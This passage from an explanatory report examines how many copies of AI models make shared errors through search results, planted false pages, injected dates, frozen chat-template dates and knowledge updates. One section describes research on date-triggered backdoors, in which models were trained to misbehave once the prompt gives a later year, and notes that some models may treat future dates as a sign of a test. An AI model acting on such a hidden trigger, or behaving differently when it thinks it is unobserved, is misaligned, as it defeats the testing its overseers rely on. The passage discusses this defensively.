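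A search engine could instead date a page by the last change to its facts. This looks feasible, since Ouyang and colleagues trained a small model that separated factual changes from cosmetic ones with 96.8% accuracy on Wikipedia sentences. Another option is to hide dates from the reranker when the question doesn't depend on them.

### False and planted pages

Some pages were already false when they were published. Full Fact found that AI summaries in Google Lens, a tool for searching by image, repeated false claims already circulating with the same clips on social media. Google attributed the errors to the summaries' sources, saying that the image search had returned pages and posts that paired the picture with false information.

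NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, has produced the longest series of measurements. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of test answers. In its broader audit that August, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT at 40%.

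The Decoder also reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero over that year, as the chatbots gained live web search. False answers nearly doubled, while correct answers rose from 51% to 65% if all the remaining answers were correct. The share of answered questions that the chatbots got wrong rose from 26% to 35%. Search seems to have led them to answer questions they would otherwise have refused, often wrongly. The models and the news also changed during the year, so search may not account for all of this.

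In one case from the August audit, which Euronews (2025) covered, six chatbots repeated the same invented claim about a Moldovan politician, and several linked to Pravda sites. The links are better evidence of a shared cause than the number of chatbots, because they show products from different companies drawing on the same group of sites. Six chatbots could repeat the same claim by chance. If ten chatbots each independently repeated a given claim 35% of the time, six or more would repeat it about 9% of the time, so one such case among ten claims would not be surprising.

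Search can therefore lead separate fleets to make the same errors. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and all four chatbots routinely relied on foreign state-owned media. An error in one of these outlets could reach users of all four, though state ownership does not in itself make a report false.

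NewsGuard's rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because its audits include leading questions and prompts that imitate people trying to spread falsehoods. NewsGuard defends these prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, arguing that they test models where the stakes are highest. The most recent audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), put the rate for 11 chatbots in January 2026 at just over 28%.

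Chatbots did better in a milder test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard picked 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked six chatbots two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

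NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. A page of links passed if at least one relevant result did not repeat the false story uncritically, which is a low bar. The chatbots still left the story unchallenged less often than the links did. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the links, although Google's did much better than Bing's. All these products draw on the open web, so the gap suggests that a model can filter out much of what a search engine returns. Chatbots may do better because they run several searches and compare sources, while a summary has to be produced quickly using little compute.

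It is hard to say how much of the remaining error comes from deliberate planting. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. That is consistent with planting, but it could also mean that those stories had little other coverage. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If so, publishing a good page on a neglected subject may protect a fleet of copies as effectively as removing a bad page.

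The main centralized defense is the search company's filter. Google now lists attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine as spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) dates this clarification to May 2026. Removing a page from the index protects every copy that uses that index. The filter can also cause new shared errors, because when it wrongly removes a true page, every copy loses that page.

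A stricter defense is to search only a collection that people have checked. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models rated political and other public claims. The models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 from stored knowledge alone, where 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average, and web search helped more but unevenly. A curated set of fact checks helped far more than open search. Such a set works only after somebody has checked the claim, so it offers little when a claim first appears.

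### The first hours of a news story

On a well-covered subject, two copies may read different pages and reach the same correct answer. Just after an event, there may be only a handful of reports, and every copy has to use them. In the tax example, the risk came from the search engine choosing the same five pages out of many. If only five pages exist and three are wrong, copies that search independently will still read the same five, as will copies of rival models, so splitting traffic between search providers would not help much.

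Even those few pages may all come from one source. When NPR's testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a fake video that imitated the magazine. A copy that reads several sites carrying the same video still has only one piece of evidence. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

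After a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon in England, Full Fact found that Google Lens's AI summary linked a video of a confrontation on a train to the attack. The video was almost certainly AI-generated. People search for images like this mostly while the event is still news, when the fewest checked reports are available.

Making models more skeptical would stop them from repeating some rumors, but they would also deny more real events, as in the Maduro case. It would be safer for the model to state how many independent reports it found and how recent they are, and to leave the question open when there are few.

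Wider searching also helps a little. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarized a Turkish source that was the only one to debunk certain conspiracy theories. He also advises asking a chatbot to look at the evidence a second time, which usually improves the answer. This probably works best when the first answer overlooked something. If nobody has written the relevant report yet, asking again a few hours later may help more.

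### Outages and withdrawn services

A search index is the database of pages that a search engine builds and consults. Few companies maintain one that covers most of the web. Google and Microsoft each have one and use it in their AI products. A developer without an index usually has to buy results through an API, a service that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

Such a service can shut down. On May 12, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would close its Bing Search APIs on August 11, as PPC Land (2025) reported. Microsoft warned that existing connections would stop working and recommended Grounding with Bing Search, which supplies web results to AI agents on its Azure cloud. According to PPC Land, this replacement costs 40% to 483% more. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) called the decision sudden and cited reports that larger customers such as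 the search engine DuckDuckGo would keep their access, so the burden seems to have fallen mainly on smaller developers.

Three months is enough time for a careful developer to switch search services, but even a smooth switch changes every copy's sources on the same day. The new service may rank pages differently or return them in another form, so the developer's tests of the old one no longer show how the product will behave.

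During an unplanned search outage, the model's requests return an error or an empty list. The product can then show an error message, try another provider or let the model answer from stored knowledge. In the last case, every copy starts relying at the same time on information that ends at the training cutoff. Unless the developer has built in a warning, missing citations may be the only sign a user gets.

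In a news test by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, GPT-5 mini was wrong 4% of the time with search and 14% without it. These rates allow a rough estimate of the effect of a shared search failure. Suppose a million copies each answer one such question a day, and search fails completely on one day in a hundred. In the formula for shared causes, q is 0.01, a is 0.14 and b is 0.04. The outages raise the mean error rate only from 4% to 4.1%, but the standard deviation is about 10,000 errors a day, compared with about 200 if the copies erred independently. On an outage day, the copies make about 140,000 errors instead of 40,000.

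That estimate may be too low for stale facts. A model that has learned an old answer is less likely to decline to answer than GPT-5 mini was on the news questions, and an empty list of results doesn't contradict the old answer. Two simple precautions are to give the model an explicit message when a search fails and to show the user that it failed. Saving recent search results would also let the fleet fall back on week-old pages instead of year-old training data.

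### When a shared source is better than a shared memory

An advantage of a shared source is that people can correct it quickly. If a government agency corrects a figure on its website, every copy that reads the page afterwards gets the right figure, whichever company built the model. An error in a model's weights remains until the developer changes them, and planted text that has entered the training data is even harder to remove.

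Because a web page can be corrected sooner than a model's weights, search can reduce errors overall even if it returns many bad pages. Suppose a rule changes, users ask about it at a steady rate, and the next update to the weights is 200 days away. Copies that answer from memory are wrong for all 200 days. If copies that search find a bad page at first, and somebody corrects it after two days, they give 1% as many wrong answers. Search can also introduce errors about unchanged rules that the weights had right, but it would take about a hundred two-day errors of that kind to cancel the gain.

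This calculation assumes that somebody notices the bad page and that questions arrive evenly. Companies can act fast once they know about a problem. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google told NPR that it had already updated some of its responses. These repairs cover particular queries, so a differently worded question might still bring up the same false story. Publishing a correction isn't always enough either. Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors in five months of asking chatbots about fake content and false claims, and multiple models gave misinformation even after the charity had written about the claims.

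Errors from outdated pages may last longest. A false story about a war attracts fact-checkers, but an old safety leaflet that was correct when it was published may draw no complaints. Errors in breaking news may be corrected sooner, but people ask most of their questions in the first hours, before a correction can help.

Search is most clearly better than relying on a model's weights for facts that change and have a reliable, maintained page, such as tax rates, office-holders and safety limits. For long-settled facts, the weights reflect many documents and one new page cannot alter them, so a model can use what it learned in training to question a page that suddenly contradicts it. This check is much weaker for recent events, which the weights don't cover, and for outdated pages, which tend to agree with old weights.

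## Putting today's date in the prompt

A model that can search for this morning's news still needs today's date to judge whether a page is recent, whether a deadline has passed or which year to put in a query. The usual remedy is date injection, which adds one line stating the date to the prompt. This needs no retraining and almost no extra computation. It also gives a very large number of copies the same input, which changes at midnight.

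### Who supplies the date

Most products put the date in the system prompt, a block of instructions and background that users normally don't see. Whether the date appears there depends on how someone accesses the model.

Anthropic supplies the date in its own apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, so developers who use Claude through the API probably have to supply the date themselves. An earlier version of the page gave the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean edition of a page with one model's prompt, contains a slot for the current date and time. In that prompt, Anthropic asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from the date in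 the slot.

OpenAI seems to add the date for API customers too. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer. The model still gave the right date, in French, after Willison added a system prompt telling it to speak French. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 could give the date with an empty system prompt.

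Google's API seems to leave developers to add the date to the prompt. tanaikech (2025) reports in *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* that Gemini could not give the date through the API until the developer's program supplied it. A user in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025) got the right date from the Gemini web app but the wrong year from AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

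For open models, which anyone can download and run, the date usually comes from the chat template, code shipped with the model that combines the system prompt and the conversation into a single text. Zahran and colleagues found a date in templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI. In the IBM and Mistral models they tested, the date is part of a default system message, so it disappears when a developer writes a different one, even if only to add an instruction about tone.

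### What a date line repairs

Putting the date in the prompt most directly improves answers that the model works out from the date, such as ages. Someone born in March 1990 is 36 in December 2026, but a copy that assumes it is December 2024 will give 34. Without a date line, nearly every copy with that default year will make the same mistake, which grows by a year every year. A forum reply in *Gemini's time question* describes a case from about 2024 in which a sample program asked Gemini 1.5 about actors' ages. The model used November 2023, the end of its training data, as the present and got the ages wrong.

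Today's date also helps a model work out whether a deadline has passed, a warranty has expired or an event is still to come. The model can also compare the date with its knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff was in January and it is now December, the model lacks eleven months of news and has a reason to search or to warn the user.

A model that has the date can still get calendar arithmetic wrong. A user in *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date* gave several Gemini models a list of dates from the current year and asked for the day of the week for each, and the models got many of them wrong.

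The main limitation of a date line is that it adds no facts about what happened after training. A model given the date "December 2026" can work out that an election must have taken place, but not who won. It can also do correct arithmetic on an outdated fact, for instance by giving the current age of someone who died last month. A model may also give answers that were already out of date when its training data ended. van Adrichem and colleagues asked small models about 18 recurring events and offices, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before instruction training, the models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time.

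### The declared year and the implied year

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured two different years to test whether language models that know what year it is also use the right tense when they write about it, as people do.

The *declared year* is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers averaged the years it gave in response to ten prompts, including direct questions and requests for a story that starts with the current year.

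The *implied year* comes from grammar. After the words "In 1960 there", the next word should be "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it should be "will", "is" or "are". The implied year is the first year y for which

P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y).

It is the point at which the model starts to treat a year as the present or the future. In the 13 models examined, these five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average.

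The implied year forms during the first stage of training, when the model learns from a large collection of documents. It differed from the end date of that data by an average of 0.85 years. The declared year settles later, when the model learns to follow instructions. Before that stage, OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave widely scattered years in response to the ten prompts, and afterwards it gave 2023 for all ten.

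The researchers then tried to change the declared and implied years with a system prompt. They trained one version of OLMo 2 1B with the sentence "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, so that it would learn to use such a line. They then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The declared year matched the prompt for 94.6% of these years, but the implied year matched for only 1.7%. For a version without this training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. When the prompt gave 2058, for example, the specially trained model's declared year was 2058, but its implied year was 2030.

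The 1.7% figure probably understates how well date lines work in practice. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only the 12 target years in that range. A rate of 1.7% is about six matches, or half of those 12. A model that ignored the prompt would have matched one. Products normally give a date within a few years of the training data, where the prompt evidently has some effect, but a method that works about half the time is not dependable.

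Larger models gave mixed results. This table shows how often each year exactly matched the prompt:

| Model | Declared year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
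| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The implied year moved to the target at most 53.3% of the time, and larger models did not reliably do better. Some of the low declared scores may come from the story prompts, since a model can reasonably set a story in another year and one odd answer shifts the average. The researchers tested no frontier model, so it is unknown whether the strongest current systems have the same split.

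Other methods did not move both years either. After training on data with every date shifted, the declared year shifted too, but the implied year matched the target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights moved whichever year the edit targeted and left the other nearly unchanged.

Using the wrong tense is a minor error in itself. A more serious problem would be a model that gives the correct date and then describes last spring's election as upcoming, because the prompt changed the date it gives but not the patterns it learned from years of older text. The study did not test for such errors.

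A widely reported mistake from January 2026 looks similar. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, asked several chatbots whether 2027 was next year. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said no, giving the current year as 2026 and next year as 2028. ChatGPT also said no, then corrected itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with "No", correctly gave the date as January 15, 2026, worked out that next year would be 2027 and then corrected itself. Gemini 3 got it right.

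Claude's answer included the date, so a missing date cannot explain its error. One plausible explanation is that people wrote nearly all of its training text before 2026, when 2027 was not yet next year. That would have made "No" a likely first word, and the model wrote it before doing the subtraction. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is right, the same mistake could return each January, and in several fleets at once, because most models learn from text written in earlier years. Letting a model reason before it answers would probably help.

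### Answers that change with the date

Date lines also cause date sensitivity. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and Zahran and colleagues measured it in different ways, and their results fit together well.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine open models, with 4 billion to 120 billion weights, under every date of 2024. They kept everything else fixed. This table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst dates on five of their six sets of questions:

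| Test | Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, multiple choice | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 4.8 | 7.3 |

The sixth set covered translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech. The average gap there was between 1.5 and 1.9 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a 100-point scale.

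The gaps were largest for math and code, where the model writes a long answer instead of picking a letter. The researchers explain that the date can change an early word, which then affects the words that follow. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step made its multiple-choice answers more sensitive to the date. Including worked examples in the prompt reduced the average multiple-choice gap across the nine models only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.3 points.

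GPT-5.1's scores varied over a week, most widely on GPQA, which also suggests that the date affects scores. But the researchers could not set the date themselves, so they could not rule out that OpenAI had changed something else overnight.

A date's effect did not carry over from one test to another, just as it did not between models. A date moved one model's scores on two multiple-choice tests in the same direction only 51% of the time, again about what chance would give. Knowing that a date lowers a model's science score therefore gives almost no help in predicting its general knowledge score on that date, so some of the effect should even out within a fleet.

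Zahran and colleagues compared individual answers instead of scores, using 96 questions from each test and nine dates between 2024 and 2026. The median churn between two dates was 6.6%, but model averages ranged from 2.7% for Mistral's 24B model to 15.9% for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face.

The wording of the answers changed far more often than the score. Depending on the model, 38% to 81% of the final answers differed in at least one character between two dates.

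A few pairs of dates had much larger effects. In the worst case, GPT-OSS-20B scored 49% on an instruction-following test with one date in the prompt and 73% with another, partly because the model sometimes looped and never finished. But this was the most extreme pair for one of 24 combinations of model and test. None of the ordinary dates in the study lowered any model's score by a statistically significant amount compared with its baseline date.

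### How much of this a fleet would feel

If daily scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst dates of a year is about five times the difference a user would typically see between two days. The best and worst of 366 days would lie about 5.9 standard deviations apart on average, compared with about 1.1 for two days picked at random. On this estimate, the average multiple-choice gap of 2.5 points corresponds to a typical difference of about half a point, and the math gap of 7.8 points to about 1.5 points.

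Churn gives a better idea of how many users might be affected, but it says little about the total number of errors. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, and flips on different questions are independent, then a test of K questions with churn c should see its score change by about

0.8 × √(c / K).

With 6.6% churn and 96 questions, the formula predicts a change of 2.1 points, close to the 2.3 points that Zahran and colleagues observed. On the coding test, where SmolLM3 had 20.5% churn, it predicts 3.7 points, and the actual average was 3.5. The date therefore seems to act much like a separate coin toss on each borderline question.

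For a fleet, the result depends on how many different questions people ask. Suppose a million copies each answer one of 10,000 equally common questions, and changing the date in the prompt switches 6.6% of the answers, about 66,000, between right and wrong. If 34,000 switch one way and 32,000 the other, the number of errors changes by only about 2,000, which the company running the fleet would hardly notice.

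When many people ask the same question, their answers can all become wrong together. If 5,000 people tap an app's suggested question, the copies all receive the same text, so a flip on that question can change all 5,000 answers from right to wrong overnight. An improvement on someone else's question offsets this loss in the average but doesn't help these users. Asking a second copy wouldn't help them either, because it would receive the same date.

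Two features of live products weaken this effect. The first is that they pick words partly at random. Suppose a new date lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49%. If the software always picks the most probable word, as it did in both studies of open models, every copy switches from the right answer to a wrong one. If it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, the share of right answers falls by only 2 percentage points. The variance in the formula for shared causes depends on (a − b)², which is 1 in the first case and 0.0004 in the second.

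Many of the flips are probably close calls of this kind. Changing the batch size affects an answer only through tiny rounding differences, yet it caused nearly as much churn as moving the date by one day. Some copies in a live product would therefore disagree on these questions even with the same date. But a date change affects every copy at once, unlike batch effects, which vary from server to server.

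Differences between prompts weaken the effect further. Users phrase questions differently, carry on long conversations and use products with different instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six wordings of the system prompt on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the wording changed accuracy about as much as the date did. A date that changes the model's answer under one company's instructions may well not change it under another's. Neither study measured a real mix of prompts, so it is unknown how much these differences weaken the effect.

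A changing date line poses the most risk to automated uses that send a fixed text with randomness turned off, such as a nightly job that sorts standard forms. If the correct answer doesn't depend on the date, an operator can leave the date line out or keep it fixed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend this for tests, along with reporting the date used. It is riskier in a live product, because somebody may later add a question that needs the date.

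### Wrong and frozen dates

A model's sensitivity to the date in its prompt mostly causes scattered errors in both directions. A wrong date is more harmful because it pushes every copy that reads it toward the same mistakes about deadlines, ages and the order of events.

The best-documented example is the chat template for Llama 3.1, which gives today's date as July 26, 2024 if the software using it does not pass in a date. SambaNova's *Chat templates*, documentation from a company that provides access to AI models, reproduces the template's code, and Zahran and colleagues found the same default. In December 2026, a copy running on this default is given a date more than two years old as today's date.

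Llama 3.2's chat template is supposed to put the current date in the prompt, but it doesn't always do so. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, rstaruch asked whether the date line was intentional, and a Meta representative replied that the newer template takes the current date automatically. But another user wrote that it was November and the template still gave July 26, 2024. One possible cause is an old software library, since the template falls back on that date if the library lacks the function that reads the clock. Zahran and colleagues also found the July date in the logs of a public leaderboard that had tested Llama 3.2 on September 27, 2024.

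Developers can fix this by passing in the date, but only if they know about the problem. Some may also have a reason to keep the date frozen. One participant in the Hugging Face discussion complained that a changing date interferes with caching, which saves money by reusing work on text the model has already processed. A developer who pasted in a sample prompt from Meta unchanged would also freeze the date, in this case at July 23, 2024.

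A frozen date can be worse than none. In tanaikech's test, Gemini said it didn't know the date when it had none, which alerts the user. A model given a false date has no cue to express uncertainty. The error is also hard to see in a chart of daily mistakes because it occurs every day. In the formula for shared causes, q is 1 for that deployment, so the frozen date raises the average error rate without adding variation between days.

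A machine's clock can also fail, and many systems fall back on January 1, 1970 or January 1, 2000 when their clocks reset. Zahran and colleagues tried both dates and found that they affected accuracy much as random dates did, with changes ranging from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 5.2. That is mildly reassuring for ordinary questions, but nothing in their tests depended on the date, so they could not have shown a model treating a contract signed in 2025 as decades in the future.

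Time zones cause smaller errors. If a server uses Coordinated Universal Time, the date in the prompt changes at 7 p.m. New York time in winter. From then until midnight, every user in New York gets tomorrow's date, and the model may say that a deadline at midnight has already passed. If someone resumes a conversation after a week and the software doesn't update the date, the model could be working with a date that is a week old.

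Sometimes a model reads two different dates. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes test prompts that contain their own dates, which conflict with the one OpenAI adds. The conflict confused some models but not others, so the tests no longer measured how well each model would do the real task. The developer asked OpenAI for a way to remove or replace the added date.

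The hidden text around the date can be wrong too. dmarkin reported in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that OpenAI's hidden API prompt gave GPT-5.4 the wrong knowledge cutoff. Someone who replied reproduced the problem and noted that the documentation put the cutoff at August 31, 2025. A model given the right date but the wrong cutoff would overestimate the time since its cutoff by 14 months and might doubt things it had learned.

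Wrong dates are easier to catch than most other shared errors because nearly every user can spot them. If an answer begins "As of December 5, 2026, you have 26 days left", someone reading it on another day will see the problem immediately. If it says only "You have 26 days left", the error is much harder to spot. Operators can also log the date line with each answer and compare it with a second clock. That would catch a frozen template on its first day, while checking ordinary test scores might never catch it.

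### A date as a common trigger

More worryingly, if training has tied some behavior to the date, every copy that reads the date line would change its behavior at about the same time, with no further action by anyone.

A model can learn to behave differently depending on the year given in its prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave well when the prompt gave one year and badly when it gave the next, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that a model can connect a year with a kind of behavior even if no training example pairs the two, because it generalizes from other things it has learned.

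Both results come from experiments designed to produce the effect, and neither shows that a released model contains such a trigger. Zahran and colleagues planted no trigger and still found that answers depended on the date, but those flips were scattered and went in both directions, whereas a trigger would change one kind of behavior in one direction. The randomness and varied wording that dilute ordinary flips would offer less protection against a trigger, because the model would not be choosing between nearly equal options.

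A link could also arise by accident. If most training examples with future dates are tests or fiction, a model may learn to treat such dates as a sign that the situation isn't real. Some of the models that mistook live systems for simulations seem to have done this. A developer could reduce this risk by including a wide range of past and future dates in ordinary training tasks.

This kind of trigger is hard to find because the behavior does not appear until the date arrives. A model could pass every test in 2026 and behave differently from January 1, 2027. Developers can run their tests with later dates before release, but this reveals a trigger only if the tests also include the kind of request the trigger affects.

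## Refreshing what the model knows

A date in the prompt can show a model how old its knowledge is, but only updating the weights makes that knowledge newer. An update helps when search is off or the model doesn't use it, and when the model lacks background that news articles leave out. It also changes what every copy knows, usually on the same day.

### How old current knowledge is

Developers publish most of the dates needed to work out a model's age. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's release date, and its *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the cutoff for both Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists September as the release month for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and an entry in an independent directory, also titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives its release date. Another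 directory entry, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, gives both dates for OpenAI's newest model.

Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*) but states no cutoff for it (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Neon*). The table therefore includes Gemini 3.8 Flash, a faster and smaller model. Its cutoff comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, and its release date is the date listed for that document in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Where a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the gap runs from the end of that month.

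| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release | Gap on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4.3 months | 5.2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months | 5.2 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 18, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 6.0 months | 6.6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4.1 months | 7.2 months |
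| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 5.1 months | 8.2 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4.2 months | 10.1 months |

These gaps are shorter than some from a year earlier. Google (2026), in a summary of its training data, gives the cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro as January 2025, almost ten months before the model came out. Gemini 3 was the model that did not accept the year Karpathy gave it.

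A new version of a model does not always have much newer knowledge. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, has the same June cutoff as Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the same March 2026 cutoff as the card for 3.8 Flash. The companies probably made these newer versions mostly by changing the later stages of training, which teach a model how to reason and behave.

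A refresh may also cover only some subjects. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash has updated information in some domains, while in others its knowledge may stop at January 2025, 22 months ago, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google probably added newer text on selected subjects to an older base, though the model card doesn't describe the method. A user who sees the date "March 2026" can't tell which subjects Google updated.

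### Training a new model

The most thorough way to refresh what a model knows is to train a new one. The developer gathers text, largely from web crawls, removes duplicates and low-quality pages, and trains on the rest for weeks or months. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and testers examine the result. The cutoff is the date when text collection ends, so every later step widens the gap between the cutoff and the release.

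Training a frontier model from scratch is far too expensive to do each month. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

Because the model learns old and new text together, new facts do not overwrite old skills. The model also tends to update related facts, because people write about them. For example, articles on the 2024 lead limit also discuss the medical checks and workplace measures that follow from it.

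The model learns less about consequences that nobody has written down. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. A new model may therefore be able to name the new minister when asked about the office, yet fail to say which office that person holds when given only the name.

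### Continued training

A cheaper method starts from the existing weights and trains them further on recent text, at the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is a large public test of updating models with newer text. The researchers used 114 snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They updated models with 3 billion weights on one snapshot after another, then compared them with models trained from scratch on all the text up to a given date.

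Combining replay, which mixes a fixed share of older text into each round, with smaller initial adjustments in each successive round kept forgetting under control. With both measures, the updated models predicted unseen web text about as well as the retrained series, which had used 2.6 times as much computation. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar result with a model of 10 billion weights in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, so the method does not seem to be limited to the smallest models. No public results show whether it works equally well at the size of Fable or Astra.

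The best amount of replay depends on the subject. Li and colleagues found replay crucial for general web pages but less so in some specialized areas, such as software documentation. This makes sense for software, where an old manual may describe commands that no longer work. Replay can also keep a model out of date, because every replayed page about the old lead limit trains it again on the old answer. A developer could leave such pages out, perhaps using the kind of small model that Ouyang and colleagues trained to spot factual changes, but that requires knowing which facts have changed.

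Continued training also doesn't remove the need for the later stages. Jindal and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that further training on raw text makes an assistant worse at following instructions. They instead updated the underlying base model, then added back the difference between the old base and the old assistant. This avoids repeating the instruction training, but the new model still needs its own safety tests.

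### Editing single facts

Training on billions of words looks wasteful when only a few facts have changed. Knowledge editing instead changes a chosen answer by altering a small part of the model's weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a widely used method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

They begin by finding where the model recalls the fact. They scramble the model's internal signals about the subject, so that it gets the answer wrong, then restore the signals one layer at a time to see which layer brings the right answer back. At that layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, by a matrix of weights W. The product Wk carries what the model recalls about the subject. The editor searches for a different list v that would make the model give the new answer, and replaces W with

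W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited layer now returns the new fact. The matrix C summarizes the other inputs the layer usually receives, and including it keeps changes to the layer's outputs for those inputs small. The procedure takes minutes at most and needs no new documents. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, by the same group, later extended it to 10,000 facts at once.

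The early success rates were far too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that earlier tests had fed models the correct answer word by word while scoring each next word. When the models had to write their own answers, success fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. When the researchers made edits one after another, as a company keeping a model current would have to, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits. Newer methods may handle more. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a million edits with high accuracy, a big improvement if accuracy stays high when models answer ordinary questions freely.

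Updating related facts is harder. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact also changes the facts that depend on it. For example, if a model is edited to say that a man has another son, it should also say that his daughter has another brother. Across about 5,000 edits, the editing methods often failed to make such changes. They had the same problem when the edit changed what the model treated as the current year.

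When many copies of a model are in use, a partial edit could be worse than none. Every copy might quote the new lead limit correctly but still recommend treatment based on the old one, and the correct figure would make the advice look current.

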